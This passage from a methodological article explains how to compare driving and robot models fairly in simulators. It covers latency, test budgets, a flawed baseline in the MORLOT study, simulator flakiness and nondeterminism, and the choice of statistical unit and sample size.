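The network could not make its next decision until the last command had taken effect, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, ignoring delay can hide a big difference between models. In the main comparison, where the simulator waited for each decision, *SWIFT* scored 80.3 and UniDrive-WM scored 79.3. *SWIFT* needs about 110 milliseconds per decision and UniDrive-WM a reported 2,500, though the times come from different graphics cards and are not strictly comparable. Nobody has shown how UniDrive-WM would drive with that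 delay, but the one-point gap is a poor guide to how the two would compare in a moving car.

Asynchronous mode accounts for the time a model takes to compute its output, but it makes the result depend on the computer. A model drives better on a faster graphics card, and worse if another program is using the card. *CARLA2Real* (2024) notes that CARLA doesn't guarantee synchronised output data in this mode.

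Two robot benchmarks avoid the problem by controlling the delay. *Roboclock* (2026) freezes the simulated world while the robot's policy computes, measures how long that took, and then moves the world forward by the same amount while the robot follows its earlier commands. The result still depends on the speed of the machine running the policy, but not on the speed of the simulator. *VLALagBench* (2026) removes both dependencies by converting a chosen delay into a fixed number of control steps. At 20 steps per second, for example, 100 milliseconds is two steps. Researchers can use this method to give A and B the delays they would have on the vehicle's computer.

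### Hours or simulations

Studies of test generators usually give each method the same number of hours, so a method run on a faster machine runs more tests. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin et al., 2023) reviews 14 papers on generators that use a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, to help choose or replace simulator runs. Eight of them measured efficiency by execution time, which is hard to reproduce on other hardware. Counting simulations avoids this problem but leaves out the time a complicated generator spends choosing each test, and studies can easily report both numbers.

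The time budget can also determine which search method performs better. Nejati and colleagues repeated one of their own studies on an automated parking system. The surrogate-guided search was ahead early on in hypervolume, a standard measure of search quality, but the plain search had caught up by 300 minutes. A single measurement would have missed either the early lead, if taken at the end, or its disappearance, if taken after an hour.

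A rule change can also easily leave tools with unequal simulation limits. In 2022 the ARCH competition, a yearly contest for tools that test control systems, dropped its cap of 300 simulations per attempt. The ARIsTEO team kept to 300 so that it could compare results with earlier years, and acknowledged that this put its tool at a disadvantage.

### How MORLOT beat random testing

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2023) introduced a test generator called MORLOT. (Haq is the Ul Haq of the offline-testing studies.) Like the agent that Wu and colleagues trained, MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to change the tested car's surroundings during a run. In CARLA, it made small changes to the weather, the lighting, a pedestrian and the car in front, to get a driving system called TransFuser to break any of six requirements, such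 as staying in its lane or not hitting the car in front. Random testing makes the same kinds of changes without learning.

Each method had ten four-hour sessions on a straight road, ten on a left turn and ten on a right turn. On all three routes, MORLOT caused violations of significantly more of the six requirements than random testing did. The difference was largest for collisions with the car in front. MORLOT caused at least one in 22 of its 30 sessions, and random testing caused none. Haq, Shin and Briand concluded that only MORLOT could control the car in front well enough to cause these collisions.

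In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the original code. They found an initially undocumented configuration option named "RL". Random testing used CARLA's sensors to detect collisions and lane departures only when this option was set to false. By default it was set to true, and random testing relied only on the distances between objects that the simulator reported. When two vehicles touched, that distance was usually close to zero but not zero, so the program recorded no collision. MORLOT didn't have this problem, because its code set the distance to the failure threshold whenever a sensor detected a violation.

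They ran random testing both ways, with 20 sessions of four hours per method on each route. These are the average numbers of violations per session:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Random testing was statistically indistinguishable from MORLOT when its sensors were on. With the sensors off, it matched the weak results in the original paper, so the original baseline very probably ran with them off. As in the original paper, random testing then recorded no collisions with the car in front, but with sensors on it averaged 1.50, 9.20 and 0.45 such collisions on the three routes. It had been causing these collisions all along, but they weren't recorded when the sensors were off. Changing how the program detected violations multiplied random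 testing's violation count by roughly three to five, while replacing random testing with MORLOT changed the count by less than 7 per cent on every route.

Haq, Shin and Briand were careful in other ways. They gave every method the same set of possible changes and the same number of hours, and ran all the methods for a given route on the same type of machine. Their discussion of validity threats covers the use of a single driving system and simulator, the rounding of states and actions, and the realism of the scenarios, but not how violations were detected.

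### What a better learner could do

Giamattei and colleagues also investigated why MORLOT did no better than chance. MORLOT stores what it has learned in tables with one row for each situation it has encountered. The original paper describes positions on a coarse grid and speeds rounded to one decimal place, which should make situations recur. The code instead joined the unrounded values of 19 variables, so almost every situation was new and MORLOT could seldom use what it had learned. Once it had found violations of the easy requirements, it also wasted time, mostly on trying to make the car hit roadside objects, which earned high rewards for closeness but never produced a collision.

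They then tested a deep reinforcement-learning agent, which uses a neural network instead of a table and can therefore apply what it has learned to similar situations. Its only goal was to make the tested car hit the car in front, and random testing kept its sensors on. On the straight road and the right turn, the deep agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. The old table-based learner, given the same single goal, was still no better than random testing, so the simpler goal alone doesn't explain the improvement.

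On the left turn, the deep agent caused fewer collisions than random testing. It received a small reward at every step for bringing the cars closer together and a million points for a collision. The agent learned to steer the car in front back towards the tested car, which reduced the distance between them but rarely led to a collision on this route. Random testing mostly sent the car in front straight ahead into an obstacle at the start of the bend, where it stopped with its tail in the lane and TransFuser ran into it. The position of one obstacle therefore strongly affected which method caused more collisions.

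### Errors in the rule itself

The two methods in the MORLOT study had different detectors, but a mistake in a shared rule can be just as misleading when someone compares results from different years. In 2020 ARIsTEO broke one requirement of the ARCH competition with a single simulation in all 50 attempts, but in 2021 and 2022 it never broke it. Nejati and colleagues found that the 2020 version of the rule had a subtraction the wrong way round, so almost any behaviour violated it at once. The 2020 simulations were also shorter, at 30 seconds instead of 100. For another requirement, the 2020 and 2021 entries used the wrong inputs, and the success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero in 2022 after the team corrected them. When a tool succeeds on the first try every time, researchers should check the rule for mistakes before they praise the tool.

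### Auditing the comparison of A and B

The most useful check is to compare a condition with itself. The researchers install a second copy of A in place of B, with B's library, bridge, computer and recorder, and run the 100 scenarios again. They can do the same with B in A's set-up. Suppose they get these collision counts:

| | In A's set-up | In B's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 15 |
| Model B | 11 | 16 |

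The original study compared the top left cell with the bottom right one and put the whole gap of six down to the model. But moving either model into B's set-up adds five collisions, and replacing A with B in the same set-up adds only one. (Some of this could be run-to-run randomness, so the researchers would need repeated runs before relying on differences this small.)

The same check would have exposed the problem with MORLOT, which has a setting for how often it acts at random instead of using what it has learned. With that setting at 100 per cent throughout, MORLOT is random testing with its own way of detecting violations. It should then have matched the random baseline, and the missing collisions would have shown that it did not.

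To find out which part of B's set-up is responsible, the researchers put B back in it and replace one layer at a time with A's version:

| Layer replaced | B's collisions | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | |
| Library | 16 | The library made no visible difference |
| Bridge | 15 | Little or no effect |
| Computer | 11 | B's commands had been arriving late |
| Recorder | 16 | Both recorders counted the same collisions |

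Replacing one layer at a time can miss causes that only have an effect together. A slow computer matters only if the simulator keeps running while the model computes. If the researchers had run everything synchronously, with the simulator waiting for the model, swapping computers would have changed nothing, and they might have wrongly concluded that B's speed would never matter. When they have reason to expect two layers to interact, as with the computer and the stepping mode, they should test all four combinations.

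Both models also need the same detector. The simplest way to ensure this is to save the position of every object and every contact event during each run, then apply one scoring program to all the files. The researchers should also stage a few collisions, for example by driving each model's car into a parked van at 20 km/h, and check that both recorders log them.

The researchers should also save the full configuration of every run, including default values, software versions, sensor settings and computing times. A program should then list every line on which A and B differ, and the researchers should explain each one. This would have caught B's slow computer, but probably not the error in the MORLOT study, where the "RL" option seems to have been set to true for both methods and the code treated them differently. The researchers therefore still need the staged collisions, even when the configuration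 files match.

Some faults do not show up in the configuration. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that process both images and language, starts a fresh simulator for every scenario so that nothing left over from one run can affect the next. It also halts the whole batch if a car is receiving commands although its model has produced no valid output, because otherwise the benchmark could credit a crashed model with driving it did not do.

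The models should also get the same number of tuning runs, on scenarios that are not among the 100 test scenarios. Suppose A's developers try 20 settings on the test scenarios and keep the best, while B runs once with its defaults. If every setting has a 13 per cent chance of a collision in each scenario, and the results are independent, the best of A's 20 settings will have about 7 collisions on average and B will have about 13. A would seem nearly twice as safe, although the two models are equally good. Rerunning A's chosen setting on 100 new scenarios would reveal this, because its count would rise to about 13.

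Tuning A and B equally can take a long time. Nejati and colleagues report that one satellite model took 90 minutes per simulation, and that all the experiments they wanted to run, including tuning, could have taken about 50 years. They did part of the work on faster models instead. If researchers don't have time to tune both A and B, running both with their developers' published settings is fairer than tuning only one.

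Sometimes a layer can't be the same for every condition. Sorokin and colleagues ran their simulators on different hardware in one set-up because BeamNG requires Windows. If a study needs two computers, researchers can run A and B equally often on each, so that neither has an advantage from the faster one. They can then compare the models separately on each computer. If B's network works only with B's bridge, researchers can't separate the effects of the two and can claim only that A with its bridge had fewer collisions than B with its bridge.

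## Checking that the simulator repeats itself

Replacing one layer of B's set-up at a time is informative only if rerunning an unchanged set-up gives about the same collision count. Suppose the researchers rerun A on its 100 scenarios with the same computer, software and settings, and count 14 collisions instead of 10. That difference is two-thirds of the gap between A and B, and comparing configuration files would not explain it.

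Designers of simulators deliberately vary the traffic, the weather or a pedestrian's hesitation because real streets vary, and some robot policies use random numbers to choose their movements. An evaluation seed determines these random values, so researchers can repeat them by reusing the seed or vary them by changing it. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) separates this intentional nondeterminism from the unintentional kind, which comes from software faults or from components not designed to repeat exactly. Unintentional nondeterminism is harder to deal with because it remains after every seed has been fixed. A scenario is flaky if its result changes between runs although neither the scenario nor the system under test has changed.

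### Why identical runs diverge

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews why game engines, the video-game software on which CARLA and many other simulators run, can give different results from the same inputs. A game engine runs a loop that reads inputs, updates the physics one or more times, and draws a frame. Game developers have had little reason to make the loop's results exactly repeatable, because players want smooth motion and don't mind if the same moves lead to a slightly different collision.

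One cause of differences between repeated runs is the length of the physics step. Many games set each step to the time the previous frame took to draw, so steps are longer when the computer is busy. In the simplest calculation method, the car moves for the whole step at the speed it had at the start. With this method, a car braking steadily from 50 km/h stops about 21 centimetres later with 50-millisecond steps than with 20-millisecond steps. Using a fixed step length removes this variation.

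A related fault is code that runs on real time instead of simulated time. Osikowicz and colleagues compare a slow computer that needs ten seconds to simulate one second with a fast one that needs two. A traffic routine set to run once per real second would run ten times per simulated second on the slow computer and twice on the fast one.

A simulator's output can also depend on the order in which its threads run. Threads are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time, and a simulator divides its work among them. When several are ready, the operating system runs one first, and which one can depend on what else the computer is doing. If the traffic thread moves a van before the sensor thread reads the van's position, the camera image shows the van one step further on than it would in the opposite order.

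Thread order can also change the results of arithmetic. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that the same additions in the same order produce the same error every time, so rounding alone doesn't make runs differ, though people often blame it. Runs differ only when something changes the order, such as a different thread schedule or a graphics card that splits a sum among its processors.

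To measure the effect, they sent cars and pedestrians along fixed points at a T-junction in CARLA, with no learned driver involved. The physics step was fixed, and the simulator ran in synchronous mode. They repeated each of six tests 1,000 times and loaded the computer's processors to different degrees. At each moment they calculated the standard deviation of every road user's position across the repeats. These are the largest values they found:

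| Road users | Collision | All data | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians | Either | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Chance and colleagues accepted at most 1 centimetre of variation between runs, and every test met that limit once they excluded heavy computing loads and everything after a collision. Collisions increased the variation most. After one car hit the pedestrian, the path of the other car, which had not been involved, also began to vary about five seconds later. Giving the simulator a higher scheduling priority reduced the variation under load but did not remove it, which suggests that thread order explains part of the effect.

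Bulat and colleagues more recently found the same pattern in CARLA. They ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, twice from an identical command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then diverged. Ending each run at the first collision would avoid this problem for A and B, because the researchers only count whether a collision happened. It would not work for a driving score, which depends on what the car does afterwards.

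A simulator can also give the same result in almost every run. In early tests by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and the other three were off by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a check of 100 repeats would miss the deviation about 74 per cent of the time.

### Hard and soft flakiness

A change of a few centimetres matters only if it affects something the study measures. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) therefore defines two kinds of flakiness for a scenario run n times. Let f₁ to fₙ be the values of one measure, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, and let t be the threshold between pass and fail.

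Soft flakiness = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

Hard flakiness: at least one fᵢ is above t and at least one is not

Suppose A's smallest gap to a cyclist ranges from 0.3 to 1.4 metres over ten runs, so the soft flakiness is 1.1 metres. If the minimum allowed gap is 0.5 metres, the scenario is also hard flaky, because A fails some runs and passes others. With a minimum of 0.2 metres, A passes all ten runs. Adding runs can widen the range but never narrow it, so soft flakiness is comparable only between scenarios with the same number of runs.

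Amini and colleagues generated random scenarios for five test set-ups, built from two simulators and four drivers, and ran each scenario ten times. They fixed the seeds they could control and used synchronous mode. For four of the set-ups they had four measures: leaving the lane, distance to other vehicles, distance to fixed objects, and distance left to the destination. They counted soft flakiness as noticeable if it exceeded 5 per cent of the largest value for that measure in that set-up. The table gives the worst measure for each:

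| Set-up | Scenarios | Verdict changed | Noticeable soft flakiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% | 65% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular stack) | 1,000 | 6% | 23% |
| CARLA, TransFuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 40% | 98% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 1,000 | 74% | 68% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% | 13% |

The soft-flakiness figures here come from the detailed counts, because the summaries disagree on whether the top of the range is 68 or 98 per cent. The 98 per cent figure reflects small variations in TransFuser's distance to its destination. That measure never varied by more than 0.08, so a scenario counted as soft-flaky if its value varied by more than 0.004. No verdict on that measure changed.

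The 74 per cent figure is for distance from other vehicles. On that measure, 744 scenarios changed verdict but only 462 had noticeable soft flakiness, so at least 282 must have changed verdict because of a small variation close to the threshold. A slightly different threshold could therefore have given a very different rate.

The last two rows are for the same simulator and driver. The lane-keeping verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios on an empty road and in about 66 per cent in a town with traffic, although the two set-ups measured lane keeping differently. A repeatability check on an empty road is therefore weak evidence of how repeatable the same simulator is in traffic. Some of the variation may have been intended, since Amini and colleagues noticed that both simulators added random noise to the camera images.

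Two of the researchers then watched recordings of 40 flaky CARLA scenarios. Only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared and left the car without ground. In 11 others, a vehicle did something abnormal, such as spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Amini and colleagues would exclude only the impossible case, but two of the 11 seem worth excluding too, because other vehicles became unstable and disturbed the tested car. Nothing in those runs broke the laws of physics, but a crash that starts this way may not be due to how the tested car drove.

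Osikowicz and colleagues used a standard benchmark instead of random scenarios. They cut the routes of the first CARLA Leaderboard into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran the driving model TF++ ten times on each. In 40 of them (31 per cent), the number of violations changed between runs. This criterion is broader than a change of verdict, because a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts as flaky even though the car fails every time. Collisions with other vehicles varied most. At one four-way stop, TF++ drove through safely in one run, got stuck facing a red car in another, and hit it in a third.

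The most variable scenario involved two simulator faults. The tested car drove straight through a street barrier in all ten runs, which should have been impossible. The collision sensor reported between zero and five collisions per run, probably because this version of CARLA could record the same contact several times in one frame. The car's behaviour looked the same every time, so a researcher who saw only the counts would have wrongly attributed the variation to the driving.

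Osikowicz and colleagues found no flaky scenarios among 200 in the lightweight simulator MetaDrive, and all vehicles followed identical recorded paths between runs. The MetaDrive experiment used a different driver and simpler scenes without pedestrians, so the two results are not a controlled comparison of simulators. MetaDrive gave repeatable results only after they made it reinitialise fully before each scenario, a step missing from the published instructions.

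### Worst-of-ten searches

Flakiness also affects comparisons of test generators. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches of 1,000 scenarios each, one that ran each scenario once and another that ran each scenario ten times and kept the worst result. With Pylot, the ten-run search found 66 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while the one-run search found 19.

The ten-run search used 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000, and the worst of ten results can never be better than the first, so this doesn't show that rerunning is the better way to search. A fair comparison would have given the single-run search another 9,000 simulations for new scenarios. The result does show how much a failure count depends on the number of runs per scenario. If a car fails 10 per cent of the time in every scenario, running 100 scenarios once each will give about 10 failures,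 and running each one ten times and keeping the worst result will give about 65.

The figures for CARLA's autopilot are harder to accept. For distance to other vehicles, the ten-run search counted 645 failures and the one-run search none. Yet in the first experiment, the verdict on this measure changed across ten runs in only 66 of 1,000 scenarios. If the same number changed here, nearly 580 of the 645 would have failed every time, and a single run would have found them. Either the two experiments differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe, or one of the counts is wrong.

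### Robots, message delays and graphics cards

Robot software often consists of separate programs that exchange messages through ROS 2, a widely used framework. A message may arrive before or after a physics step, depending on how busy the computer is. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) reports that the results of one simulation varied across 30 runs with identical settings, even without artificial sensor noise. The paper attributes this partly to a lack of synchronization between ROS 2 programs.

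*GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) runs the learning program and the Gazebo simulator in a single process, without ROS 2 messages between them, so that each of a drone's commands takes effect at the next physics step. The drone's path was practically identical over 100 trials. With ROS 2 messages, the delays varied and the paths drifted apart. Five training runs from the same seed produced identical networks, whereas the final reward varied by about 7 per cent between seeds.

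The guarantee covers positions, speeds and other states that the program reads directly from the simulator. It does not cover rendered camera images, so a drone that flies by camera still needs its own check. Removing the messages can also make the test less realistic. If the finished robot will use ROS 2, its commands will arrive with varying delays, and a test without delays does not show how the robot behaves under them.

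Simulators for robot learning often run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics card. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven such simulators with a steel ball that rolls down a ramp into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes. They ran 16 identical copies at once, repeated the batch ten times with fixed seeds, and compared where the cubes lay after five seconds. To compare two outcomes, they matched each cube in one with a cube in the other so that the total distance between matched cubes was as small as possible, then averaged those distances.

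| Simulator | Between copies in one batch | Between batches |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis, MJX | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4.2 cm | 0 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4.8 cm | 0 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0 cm | 1.4 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Madrona | 32.5 cm | 11.5 cm |

The cubes have 2-centimetre edges, so a difference of 4 centimetres is two cube widths. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to changes in the order of additions. These changes can alter the order in which the simulator handles contacts, and the resulting differences can grow as the cubes collide.

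Running a whole study twice could easily be a misleading check of repeatability in Isaac Lab and ManiSkill. The second run would match the first exactly, even though copies of the same scene within each run had ended up in different states. If A's copy of a scenario sits in slot 3 and B's in slot 7, part of the difference between them may come from the slots. These test results cover only one scene on one graphics card, and other scenes or hardware may give different results. The zeros for Genesis and MJX are therefore encouraging, but they don't guarantee that either simulator would repeat a scene such as a robot hand holding a cup. Conversely, Bulat and colleagues found that Isaac Sim, on which Isaac Lab is built, repeated their warehouse scenes exactly on their own set-up.

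### A check before the main study

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiments. At five minutes per run, that takes 25 hours. For A and B it takes 50, because one model may be more sensitive to small disturbances than the other. With what the other studies found, the procedure might look like this:

1. Install the version of the simulator that the main study will use, run any repeatability tests that come with it, and fix the physics step and every seed.
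2. Draw the 30 scenarios at random from those planned for the study. Hand-picked scenarios tend to be the simple ones.
3. Run each scenario ten times with each model, on the same computer and under the same load as in the main study. Mix up the order, so that anything left over from the previous scenario has a chance to show.
4. If the simulator runs many copies at once, put the same scenario in several slots and also repeat the whole batch.
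5. Save the paths of all road users as well as the verdicts, and report how many verdicts changed and how far each measure ranged.
6. For each flaky scenario, find the first moment at which two runs differ, and watch the recordings from there.

Ten runs are enough to expose a scenario whose verdict changes often, but they miss many in which it rarely does. If a model fails a scenario with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing both verdicts in r runs is

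P = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ − pʳ

A scenario that fails 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten runs. One that fails 5 per cent of the time has only about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one pass and one failure in ten runs, and raising that chance to 90 per cent would take 45 runs.

The 30 scenarios make up for some of this. If one planned scenario in ten is flaky and each flaky one fails 5 per cent of the time, the check would still find nothing in about 29 per cent of studies. A clean result is therefore good evidence against widespread, frequent flakiness, but it doesn't prove that the simulator is deterministic. Comparing the saved paths is more sensitive than comparing verdicts, because the paths can differ even when every run passes.

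Amini and colleagues tried to avoid reruns by training classifiers to recognise a flaky scenario from its settings and a single run. At least 89 per cent of the scenarios they flagged were flaky, and they missed 7 to 24 per cent of the flaky ones, depending on the set-up. But each classifier works for only one combination of simulator and driver, and was trained on 1,000 scenarios that had already been run ten times each. For a study of 100 scenarios, running each one ten times takes fewer runs than training a classifier this way.

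### Fixing, repeating or modelling the variation

If the check finds flaky scenarios, it is best to remove the cause, provided this doesn't change what the study is about. Researchers can restart the simulator before each scenario, close other programs, run fewer simulations at once, or install a version without the faulty sensor. They should be warier of making the scenarios easier. Amini and colleagues mention an earlier study that dealt with flakiness by removing the traffic lights, so its result doesn't apply to junctions with lights.

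Repetition can average out the variation that remains. The researchers run every scenario several times with each model and record the share of runs that failed, so a scenario in which A collides in three of ten runs adds 0.3 to A's total. Counting a scenario as failed if any of its ten runs failed would be reasonable for finding out whether A can fail there, but it would make the comparison unfair to a model that fails occasionally in many scenarios. Over 100 scenarios, a model that fails 10 per cent of the time in each would get a count of about 65. A model that always fails in 20 scenarios and never in the other 80 would get only 20, although it fails twice as often overall.

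When there is no time to repeat every run, the analysis can still account for variation between runs. Bulat and colleagues treated each CARLA run as a random draw from the outcomes its scenario could produce. They pooled the runs for each corridor width and resampled them to calculate intervals, so simulator noise made the intervals wider. Reusing a traffic seed would not have accounted for this noise, because the seed did not reproduce the run. Even in a perfectly repeatable simulator, the same seed gives models A and B the same traffic only at the start, because the other cars react to what each model does.

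### Discarding flaky scenarios

Some studies drop flaky scenarios. One that Amini and colleagues cite excluded between 1 and 5 per cent of its tests for flakiness. Every remaining failure can then be reproduced and debugged. But a scenario often switches between pass and fail because the car only just avoids a crash, and these close calls are among the most informative cases in a safety study.

Dropping them can also reverse a comparison. Suppose A's collisions always occur in the same 10 scenarios, while B always collides in 4 scenarios and collides half the time in 24 others:

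| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a collision in every run | 10 | 4 |
| Scenarios with a collision in half the runs | 0 | 24 |
| Average collisions per 100 scenarios | 10 | 16 |
| Collisions after dropping the 24 flaky scenarios | 10 of 76 | 4 of 76 |

B is more dangerous than A, but most of its collisions happen in scenarios that the researchers would discard. In the remaining scenarios, B looks more than twice as safe as A.

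*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) weakens the main argument for discarding flaky failures, which is that engineers can't debug what they can't reproduce. Delta debugging repeatedly cuts away part of a failing test and checks whether the rest still fails. The usual method judges each cut by one run, which doesn't work if the failure comes and goes. Valle and colleagues instead ran a shortened test 30 times and compared its failure rate and the way it failed with those of the original. Faster versions of their method tried most cuts once and did the full 30 runs only when needed.

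The three systems tested vary from run to run for different reasons. A lift dispatcher uses a randomised algorithm in a deterministic simulator, a small rover gets its variation mainly from Gazebo and ROS, and a robot arm's policy turns random noise into movements. The shortened tests frequently reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because cutting the early part of a run leaves fewer chances for it to go differently. The rover's shortened test started just before the bend where it left the track.

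Their rule for accepting a cut is fairly loose. If the original failed in 15 of 30 runs, a shortened test that failed in 12 would still pass the comparison of failure rates. A search through many candidates also tends to pick some that failed often in their 30 runs by chance, so anyone quoting the new failure rate should measure it again in fresh runs.

For A and B, it makes sense to discard a scenario only when the recordings show a simulator fault, such as a barrier that cars can drive through. Any scenario discarded for one model should be discarded for both. All other flaky scenarios should stay in, with their failure rates. In the example above, a reader who saw only the 76 stable scenarios would choose the wrong car.

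## Choosing the number of runs and the statistical test

Once the researchers have dealt with simulator faults and flaky scenarios, suppose they still count 10 collisions for A and 16 for B. They now need to know how much of that gap could be luck. Chance enters a simulator experiment in several places:

- The training seed fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data, so training the same design twice gives two different drivers.
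- The 100 scenarios are a sample, and another 100 of the same kind would give other counts.
- A different evaluation seed can change the result of a run.
- A test generator has a seed of its own, which determines the scenarios it tries.

### What the claim requires researchers to repeat

The unit of analysis is the thing that researchers must repeat independently to support a claim. It changes with the claim, even when the simulator runs look the same:

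| Claim | What to repeat | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model A collides less often than trained model B in these 100 scenarios | Runs, with new evaluation seeds | Run |
| A collides less often than B in scenarios of this kind | Scenarios | Scenario |
| The method that trained A produces safer models than the method that trained B | Training, with new training seeds | Trained model |
| One test generator finds more failures in A than another | Searches, with new generator seeds | Search session |

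If the simulator is perfectly repeatable, the first claim needs no statistical test, because A has 10 collisions and B has 16. The third claim needs several trained models per method. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends training systems with different seeds to judge a method, and also varying the training data if the conclusion should hold for other data.

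More runs of one model cannot replace more trained models. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two network designs on a grid-world benchmark, separates four sources of variation. With scenarios in place of its maps, the variance of a method's average score is

V = σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_scen/n_m + σ²_seed×scen/(n_s n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s n_m n_r)

Here n_s is the number of trained models, n_m the number of scenarios and n_r the number of runs of each model in each scenario. The four σ² terms are the variances due to training seeds, scenarios that are harder for every model, scenarios that are harder for particular models, and randomness between runs. Only a larger n_s shrinks the first term.

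Suppose a training method produces models that collide in 13 per cent of scenarios on average, but the true rates of individual models vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If every run uses a newly drawn scenario, the estimate of the method's average rate has these standard errors:

| Trained models | Runs per model | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.2 points |
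| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Ten models with ten runs each provide more evidence about the method than one model with 10,000 runs. Training ten models may take far more resources than simulating 10,000 runs, and a team that can train only one model per method should limit its claim to the models it tested.

### Pseudo-replication

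Pseudo-replication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. Suppose the researchers run each of the 100 scenarios 100 times in a repeatable simulator. They get 1,000 collisions for A and 1,600 for B, and a test that treats all 20,000 runs as independent gives a p-value with 35 zeros after the decimal point. The repeat runs add no information, because every scenario repeats its first result. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a similar mistake as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times", and warns that it can make confidence intervals wrong by more than a factor of ten.

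Shared training is a less obvious source of dependence between models. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 25 separately pretrained language models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. It includes only one fine-tuned version of each, because the full set of 125 would form clusters that share a pretrained network. Five driving models fine-tuned from one pretrained vision network would also form a cluster.

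Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, show how much the choice of statistical unit can affect a confidence interval. They trained simulated drivers in MetaDrive with and without an extra reward from a model that compares images with text. On the hardest setting, they trained ten drivers per method and tested each in 50 episodes. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent gives a 95 per cent interval for the reduction of 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points. Tetteh and Fleming instead treated each trained driver as the unit and got 3.2 to 21.8, which is about 1.7 times as wide.

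They also trained more models with the same effective configuration. The new models' rate differed from the old models' by 7 to 8 points on each of three difficulty settings, so retraining alone produced differences more than half as large as the improvement. They concluded that they could detect the direction of the effect but that their estimate of its size was imprecise.

One session with a test generator is a single observation of how well the generator works, even if it finds 51 failures, because the search often stays near failures it has already found.

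### Ten collisions against sixteen

The second claim in the table is that A collides less often than B in scenarios of this kind. The p-value for this claim is the probability of a gap in collision rates at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

If A and B had each driven a different random set of 100 scenarios, the usual test would compare the gap with its standard error. The pooled collision rate is 26/200 = 0.13, so

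z = (0.16 − 0.10)/√(0.13 × 0.87 × 2/100) = 0.06/0.0476 = 1.26

and p is about 0.21. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways to divide 26 collisions between the models, gives about 0.29. Neither result comes close to 0.05.

An interval is more useful than either p-value because it shows which differences between A and B are compatible with the data. Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when rates are low, gives 95 per cent intervals of 5.5 to 17.4 per cent for A and 10.1 to 24.4 per cent for B. Newcombe's method combines these into an interval of −3.5 to +15.5 percentage points for B minus A, so B could be much worse than A or slightly better.

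Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size. If the true rates are 10 and 16 per cent, a study with 100 scenarios per model has a power of only about 24 per cent. The usual target is 80 per cent, and the number of scenarios per model it requires is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_B − p_A)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. For these rates, n is about 490. A study of 100 scenarios would also exaggerate the gap whenever it did reach significance, because the gap would usually have to be nine or ten collisions or more to do so, when the true one is six.

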